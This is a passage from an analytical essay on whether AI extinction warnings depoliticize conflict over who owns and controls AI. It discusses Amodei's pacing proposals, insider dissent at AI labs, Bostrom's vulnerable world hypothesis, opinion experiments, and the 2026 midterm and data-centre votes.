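Unlike the signatories of the one-sentence statement, Coxon blamed two companies. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that it would, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people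 justify pushing ahead. This is close to O'Sullivan's account of the race, although Coxon takes extinction much more seriously.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon in a public reply the next day and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. He added that the company was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. This is an odd admission from a supposedly competent guardian. Yet he stayed at the company, and the same people kept making the decisions. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes it would help to stop alone.

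Coxon was an unusual dissenter by Rancière's standard. His post had more than 115 million views partly because he had worked on the systems he was criticizing. By contrast, the board in the AI Safety Board example did not count what the contract workers said as evidence about safety. Coxon's resignation challenged the companies' authority without changing who counts as an expert.

### Amodei's proposals for a slower race

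A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

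Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can punish a bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators on similar pay would depend on people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

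This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation, but Amodei had also asked governments to require the same access at other companies. Such a law could meet part of the objection by giving evaluators public funding and the power to report violations. He also wrote that society must have a say in how AI "is used", and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation. People could accept both points and still have no say in the more basic questions of whether a company builds a more powerful system and who owns it.

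### The unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many staff hold each view.

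The report describes a conflict between people who disagree about more than the machine. But the debate took place mostly inside two companies, and the public heard about it through a journalist. Staff who want to halt training may be able to persuade an executive, while someone outside the company would need a regulator or a legislature to take up the demand.

One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell the results through limited products for business and science. This could prevent criminals from using the models directly, but it would also leave the companies with abilities that nobody else had. That is close to O'Sullivan's picture of the guardian, and it would make lasting rule by a small group easier. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even when this was costly.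 OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could improve itself without human direction and slow development at the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This counts against the charge of capture, because a company mainly interested in convenient rules would probably prefer one federal law that prevented states from adding their own.

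Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. If its nearest competitor were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. The company planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. These measures do slow Anthropic down, but the company chose how long they would last and can change them unless a law makes them compulsory.

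Amodei still described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs, but hardly argues for it. Amodei's proposed laws would give the government some control over the speed of development. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, though, and Coxon thought no company should make that kind of decision alone.

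## Deadlines, inevitability and the promised future

When Amodei calls a halt infeasible, he is partly making a claim about time. Three such claims are common in debate about AI, and each narrows political choice in a different way:

- Disaster is near, so there is no time to argue.
- The technology is coming anyway, so people can only choose how to manage it.
- A transformed future awaits, so present conflicts matter less.

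Garibay-Petersen and colleagues treat speed and unavoidability as one theme, but a person can believe any one of these claims and reject the others.

### An example of each claim

In February 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two or ten. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes this as a timeline for the apocalypse. Counted from the interview, the range runs from early 2026 to early 2034. The first date has passed, but this does not refute the forecast, because the range extends to 2034.

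A deadline limits how long people can argue, but it does not determine what they decide. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut development down. Amodei also thinks time is short, but wants development to continue under new laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He proposes that outsiders test the largest models for four kinds of danger and that the government be able to block unsafe ones. A parliament in a hurry could still choose between these two plans. Haste mainly hurts people who have no plan ready. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay, whereas the contract workers in the AI Safety Board example might need months to write one.

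Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, also presented AI as inevitable, calling the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or even since people learned to control fire. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones would carry on. The most he could envisage was a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully.

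By September he was proposing that companies and governments agree on limits to the rate of progress. Nothing about transistors had changed in eight months, so his earlier statement is better understood as a forecast of what companies and governments would accept, although he could say that he was still proposing only moderation. Such a forecast can help make itself true, because people rarely campaign for something they believe is impossible. Müller and Spielkamp make a related objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that people who assume superintelligence is coming treat it as a constraint on every other policy, when they should treat it as one outcome that the public may promote or avoid.

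Müller and Spielkamp also quote an example of the third claim. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call it a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI first and then "rely on it to solve our other problems". They think this makes sense in many cases, but warn that some problems will arise before superintelligence can help. Someone who accepts the plan without that warning would think a dispute over wages or pollution can wait, because superintelligence will be much better at solving it.

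### Apocalypse with a paradise attached

Swyngedouw's "apocalypse forever" never arrives and promises nothing better afterwards, whereas writers on AI have often promised a great deal. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the world, a longing for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

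Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes the apocalyptic beliefs in the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They see the human body as the source of alienation, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect machines to soon become far more intelligent than people, who will then copy their minds into computers and live forever as software. Ancient believers trusted God's plan to bring about the new world, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil trust evolution and the exponential improvement of computers. Their story therefore combines inevitability with a promised future, but it contains little catastrophe, since they welcome the change.

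Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes held ceremonies for new factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In these examples people welcome robots into the existing world and do not expect machines to free them from it. Geraci's evidence is largely anecdotal and cannot show that religion caused the difference, but it does show that people can expect different futures from the same machines.

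Lagerkvist and colleagues find a darker tone in more recent statements. They use "prophetic memory" to mean patterns of speech from the biblical traditions that people in the AI industry reuse without intending to. Biblical prophets combined doom with salvation, since a warning also gave hope that people might still avert the disaster. The researchers see the same combination in Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2022 that people could cure all human diseases and "build new realities", and in May 2023 signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

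The comparison between AI forecasters and prophets is illuminating but hard to falsify. Lagerkvist and colleagues deliberately looked for texts that combined AI with apocalypse, so they cannot say how common such talk is. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If both claiming and denying the role count as evidence, the label applies to anyone who makes a forecast about AI.

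A warning's resemblance to an old story also doesn't affect whether it is true. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, thinks the similarities make AI warnings less relevant to policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. But a doctor who tells a smoker to quit or die also describes a bad way of life, a coming ordeal and a chance of rescue, and the smoker should still look at the X-ray to judge the warning.

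The record of earlier predictions is a more serious reason for doubt. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* covers a century of them, from the fear after the First World War that new weapons would end civilization to the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s. This record is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident about a date, but it cannot settle whether extinction will happen, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

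In *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, Mascareño (2024) compares climate change and AI. He argues that in both cases people present a future catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable through action now, usually meaning that disaster will come if nothing changes. According to Mascareño, such stories give the present a moral meaning, justify political action and help raise money, but they also oversimplify causes, push other possible futures aside and encourage ritual in place of explanation.

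Mascareño's account supports only part of the post-political argument. He thinks apocalyptic stories narrow the range of futures, as Swyngedouw would expect. But he also thinks they mobilize the public effectively, and mobilized people may start to disagree about what to do.

The contrast between a bleak climate story and a hopeful AI story is not absolute. *Two concepts of apocalypse and apocalyptic history today* (2024) argues that even the new apocalyptic history in climate debates centres on a promise. And Yudkowsky's forecast, at least as the Guardian reported it, offers no paradise. Pairing extinction with abundance is most typical of people building AI, since they need a reason to keep building it.

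### Who will own the abundance

If the best possible outcome is that the present continues, people can fight over who bears the burden of saving it, but they have no new wealth to divide. If they are promised abundance, they will want to know who gets it. Thelot asks "Who gets to be saved?" and doubts that a technological utopia would be shared any better than the earth's resources are now.

Amodei hopes AI will bring a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He also imagines AI companies and their suppliers worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of the American economy in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, which Elon Musk had already passed by Amodei's estimate. A promise that AI will benefit "everyone" leaves open whether this new wealth would be shared, and among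 whom. Divided equally, $30 trillion would give each of the world's 8 billion people $3,750, or each of 340 million Americans about $88,000.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which the main task is to let everyone share in the benefits. His proposals include higher taxes on capital gains or AI companies, a basic income and capital accounts for all. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's January essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies would redistribute a good deal of money, but most would leave control of the models where it is, and donors would still choose which causes to fund.

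The promised future still encourages delay. Amodei describes his economic measures as ways to buy time, and hopes that AI can later help restructure markets so that they work for everyone. But by then the people who control the AI would have a large say in how it did so. Amodei also gives a reason to settle the matter earlier. He writes that democracy depends on the economy needing the population, and that this may stop being true.

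### Emergency and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom has developed a much more careful argument about emergency powers than James Lovelock's passing suggestion that Britain might have to suspend democracy for the climate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

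His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
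2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

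He sees little hope of halting technology in general or changing human motives enough, which leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate preventive policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. For global governance, he writes that a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would in theory be enough.

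How much surveillance and international enforcement is necessary depends on the kind of danger. In Bostrom's scenario of much worse global warming, states need a way to make one another cut emissions but don't need to watch everybody, because dangerous emissions build up slowly and officials can punish polluters afterwards. A weapon that anyone could make at home would require far closer surveillance. AI could resemble either case, and the argument for watching everyone becomes stronger if dangerous models no longer come from only a few companies.

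A democrat can object that the emergency would have no end. Lovelock compared his suspension of democracy to wartime, but knowledge of an invention does not end as a war does. The 99 percent test does not solve the problem, because a camera that can catch a bomb-maker can also catch the organizer of an illegal strike. Dissensus in Rancière's sense often begins with a small group breaking a rule that most people accept. Bostrom also refers to disapproval by a large majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", so powerful people's objections would count for more.

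Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. But he replies that there might be only hours or days between the discovery of a black ball and its first use, which is too short to build a surveillance system, let alone debate one. States could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

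The reply is convincing for a weapon that anyone can make, but it does not show that the public has to give up the decision. A legislature could debate the system years before an emergency, restrict it to particular materials and laboratories, and require a new vote to extend it. Bostrom himself mentions narrower measures, such as letting a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, broad powers would do harm and might not bring any benefit.

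### The consensus that AI must be built

Any post-political consensus on AI may lie in the belief that somebody will and should build it, rather than in the extinction warning. Marc Andreessen dismisses the danger and says there is a moral obligation to build AI, while Amodei warns of catastrophe and is building it. They disagree about safety, regulation and speed, but both take that belief for granted, and in Mouffe's terms it is hegemonic.

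People usually defend this view by pointing to markets or to rivalry with other countries, especially China. These two reasons can support different policies. Rivalry with China is a reason to limit chip exports, but Amodei complained in January that American politicians had largely rejected such limits, and he blamed the trillions of dollars to be made from AI. Supporters of chip sales can answer that exports keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, his complaint suggests that commercial interests can prevail when the two reasons conflict.

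A rivalry can also serve as a justification after the rival is gone. Bostrom recalls that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. They kept working after Germany was defeated.

Rivalry makes AI inevitable only if governments have certain preferences. Suppose that each of two governments would most like to build superintelligence alone. Its second choice is that both stop, its third that both build, and its last that it stops alone. Each then does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint halt to a race. Now suppose both become convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. A joint halt then becomes the best outcome for each. A government might still build if it expected the other to, but the obstacle is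 now mistrust, which inspections can reduce.

People who fully believe the extinction warning therefore have less reason to think the race is inevitable. Amodei's remaining objection is that there is no way to enforce a halt. That is a serious problem, and Scher and colleagues have proposed a treaty intended to solve it.

A call to stop partly breaks the consensus that AI must be built. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence treats building superintelligence as something the public may refuse. Many people behind such calls also warn of extinction, so here the warning opened a question that companies and governments had treated as settled. But a ban on superintelligence would leave today's models and their owners in place. Campaigners could also argue for a halt in a post-political way, by saying that survival leaves no room for disagreement and dismissing, for example, a patient who hopes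 AI will lead to a cure.

Bostrom takes a position between calling for a general halt and treating technological development as inevitable. He argues that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they can still affect the order, and should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. A delay can also change who is in power when a technology arrives.

### Halting a technology before it exists

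Climate politics has no close equivalent to a ban on superintelligence. Fossil fuels heated homes and ran factories long before most people worried about carbon dioxide, so climate campaigners have to replace something that billions of people depend on. The protesters at Copenhagen who demanded that fossil fuels stay in the ground wanted to prevent new extraction, but the technology was already old.

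The closest parallel is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Bostrom advises against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own. In 2021 a Harvard team's plan to test a research balloon over northern Sweden was halted after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected, although the flight would not have released any particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The objectors treated starting the research as a political decision, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence do.

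In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that it would be impossible to abolish flying, even to prevent the bombing of cities. "We have never known mankind go back on a new invention," he said, as Palladium recounts. Superintelligence has not been invented yet, so a halt now would deny people gains they hope for, whereas a rapid end to fossil fuels would take away things they already use. But this difference is shrinking, because many people will have a stake in superintelligence before anyone builds it. Amodei wrote in January that data centres already accounted for a substantial part of American economic growth, and that this tied the government's interests to those of the technology companies.

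## Has the extinction warning quieted conflict over who controls AI?

The last step of the argument about AI is about consequences. Once extinction warnings spread, people supposedly stop fighting over who owns AI, who decides about it and who gains from it. This step combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. People who hear the warning worry less about the harm AI is already doing. If they stay as worried as people who have not heard it, the claim is false.
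2. The warning crowds ownership and power off the agenda of legislators, officials and journalists. Evidence against this would be that these subjects keep or increase their share of attention as warnings multiply.
3. The warning weakens organized opposition to the AI companies. This is wrong if unions, residents' groups and campaigners gain supporters, especially if the warning itself brings them in.
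4. The warning brings leaders of parties, companies and governments to a consensus. A lasting public quarrel among them would refute this.

The first three claims depend on a comparison with a world in which nobody had issued the warning. Researchers can make that comparison for the first claim by showing the warning to some people and not others. For the second and third, they mostly have the public record, which can show that a conflict exists but rarely what caused it. The fourth is the easiest to refute, because evidence that leaders disagree is enough to show they have not reached a consensus, whatever the reason.

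### Three experiments on concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not tone.

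Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. "Significant" means statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | none reported | +0.25, significant |
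| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | none reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | none reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | none reported | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible and, if anything, slightly raised concern about present harm too. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May favours the critics, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. The June estimate of +0.11 (P = 0.45) implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a very small fall. Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

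This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, because many people in the control group had probably seen extinction warnings before 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing more. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

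### Jobs, children and extinction in a message test

People can be worried and still do nothing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

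Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents also often picked the messages about inequality and mental health as the least persuasive.

The ranking cannot show that the extinction message puts anyone off. It does suggest that the message is a poor way to recruit opponents of the AI companies, but a message that few people find compelling is also unlikely to distract many of them from conflict over jobs. Inequality, the theme closest to ownership, ranked below jobs and children. This complicates the post-political argument, because people may neglect ownership for reasons other than the extinction warning.

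Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Swyngedouw would recognize this as depoliticization, since it turns a question about how employers use AI into a private duty to learn new skills, but here it happens without any appeal to apocalypse.

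The researchers themselves take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, will also reduce catastrophic risk. So some people who fear extinction are trying to draw public attention to present harms, the opposite of what the first claim predicts.

### Why neither study shows who controls the agenda

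Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI. Voters care most about jobs, but the chair gives eight days to loss of control, two to jobs and none to ownership. Both studies could have produced the same results in that country, because they asked members of the public what they thought, and the chair set the timetable. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping an issue from coming up for decision is itself a form of power.

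*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and economic harms less visible.

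There is little evidence about the agenda itself. Bareis and colleagues found that academic papers on existential risk rarely discuss ownership, but that omission need not keep the subject out of parliament. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years, 23.5 percent included the centralization of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent, while dangerous AI capabilities were slightly lower, at 21.6 percent. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry* that the options under discussion there range from voluntary cooperation to nationalizing the AI companies, though discussing an option is still far from a party putting it to the voters.

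The extinction warning does not seem to have led many people to look for rules on AI, judging by Google searches, which are a rough guide to public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement appeared in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were covering suicides linked to chatbots.

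### Three camps that disagree about who should hold power

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text from each of three camps. The first, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who warn of extinction. The second, Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", represents those who want to accelerate AI. The third comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which criticizes the harm AI already does to marginalized communities.

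The three would put different people in charge. MIRI wants governments to coordinate worldwide so they can halt or strictly regulate the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts markets and entrepreneurs, and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to help choose and design research, be paid for that work, and be free to refuse a harmful system. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that these are "deeply conflicting visions of society itself".

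The projects are about as clearly opposed as Mouffe could want, but Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists", which treats them as people with no legitimate cause. DAIR comes closest to Rancière because the people researchers usually study would become researchers themselves.

The comparison also gives critics of the warning some support, because Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which narrows the choices that seem possible. But Andreessen and DAIR do this as well as MIRI, so the habit does not come from talk of extinction. Because the study covers only one text per camp, it cannot show how many people hold each view. MIRI's text also represents only part of its camp, since many signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration oppose both superintelligence and monopolies. The researchers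 also leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

### Vance and Trump against the warning

The warning had not united political leaders by February 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports this speech and adds that officials later reconsidered because of a powerful new model.

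The reconsideration had limits. In September 2026, after Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace, Vance told reporters that so many companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He accepted that AI had risks and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, but he did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). Two weeks later, he dismissed the idea that AI would become a "Skynet" that seizes nuclear weapons, but warned that the strongest models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

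In early October Vance compared the alarm about AI, and attempts to regulate it, with governments' response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). He treated the pandemic as a reason to distrust alarm, whereas the signatories of the 2023 statement had compared AI with pandemics to show how seriously governments should take AI.

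President Trump went further, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He called recent concern about its risks a "hoax" and part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Senate Democrats, who were on the other side along with the company heads, complained in August about unpredictable rules while the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished voluntary scheme for testing models' cybersecurity risks, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. In mid-September Congress had still not agreed on safeguards, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

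This quarrel is strong evidence against the fourth claim. In Swyngedouw's account of climate populism, leaders accept the warning and stay in charge. Here the heads of the leading companies issued the warning themselves, and the president and vice president rejected their request for rules.

Most of the quarrel was about safety and speed, but some also suspected that safety regulation could give large AI companies more control. In Paris, Vance had already suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. According to Newsquawk's summary, *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, he said on another occasion that the biggest risk from AI was a "hyper-monopolist" able to influence the government, and that workers needed a seat at the table. He had looked at pro-union legislation but not pushed for any. At the conservative Heritage Foundation,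 Swanson (2026) argued in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that the ultimate threat was a partnership between government and large AI companies "under the guise of safety", and recommended competition.

The warning led these conservatives to ask who would control AI, because they distrusted the people issuing it. Their answer is more private companies, so private ownership itself goes unchallenged. Trump's "hoax" claim is less political than it sounds because, like the climate denial that Lievens and Kenis criticized, it makes policy depend on whether the danger exists and avoids the question of how much danger people should accept for growth.

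### Campaign money and the midterm elections

The same conflict reached the elections through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, has backers connected to OpenAI and to the investment firm a16z, which Andreessen co-founded. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such industry groups aim to block state AI rules and punish legislators who push them. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, favours regulation.

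Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. He lost in June, but said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

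After that the groups became more careful, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

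That reads too much into the vote, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups that favoured safety rules did well. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were also the two strongest themes in the message test.

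The campaign groups fought over whether states may regulate AI companies. That is partly a dispute about control, because the outcome determines which public body can give a company orders. But a company could lose the dispute completely and still own its models.

Mouffe would welcome a contest in which the losers can try again in two years, but she would see two defects in this one. First, candidates of both parties raised the same worries, so a voter could not easily choose between opposed programmes for AI. Second, adversaries have to know who is opposing them, but Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

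### The votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

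These conflicts were between residents and the companies that wanted to build near them, over control of the residents' land, water and electricity. They make it hard to maintain that nobody fights the AI industry any more, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of the extinction warning, because people would have the same reasons to oppose a data centre that stored holiday photographs. The warning may have added to general distrust of AI companies and so won some votes, or it may have made no difference.

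The votes also have a weakness that Swyngedouw and Oosterlynck saw in the dispute over aircraft noise in Brussels, where each district could try to push the noise onto another. A town that refuses a data centre may send it to a poorer town further away. But if enough places refuse, they slow the construction of AI itself and challenge the assumption that somebody will and should build it.

Rancière would probably hesitate to call these votes dissensus. The residents were already voters using a procedure the law gave them, so nobody had to recognize them as equals for the first time. The votes would come closer if residents used them to claim a say in what the electricity is for, and the companies replied that this was none of a town's business.

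### "Human control" at the United Nations and in Burnham's compact

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes how world leaders discussed AI at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and so took part in the dispute he describes. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", the presidents of France and Finland asked for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

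The dispute was between governments that wanted international controls and an American president who did not. It was mainly about safety, and about whether international bodies or individual states should be responsible for it. The company heads were closer to the governments' position. The phrase "human control" again does not specify which humans should have it.

Aguirre thought the week's proposals were too mild, and he blamed "Silicon Valley". He demanded licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to AI that improves itself, and a ban from national markets for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. These demands would take a good deal of power from the companies, so in this case a strong belief in catastrophic risk came with more conflict over control. Like SB 53, the demands would regulate the companies' owners but not replace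 them.

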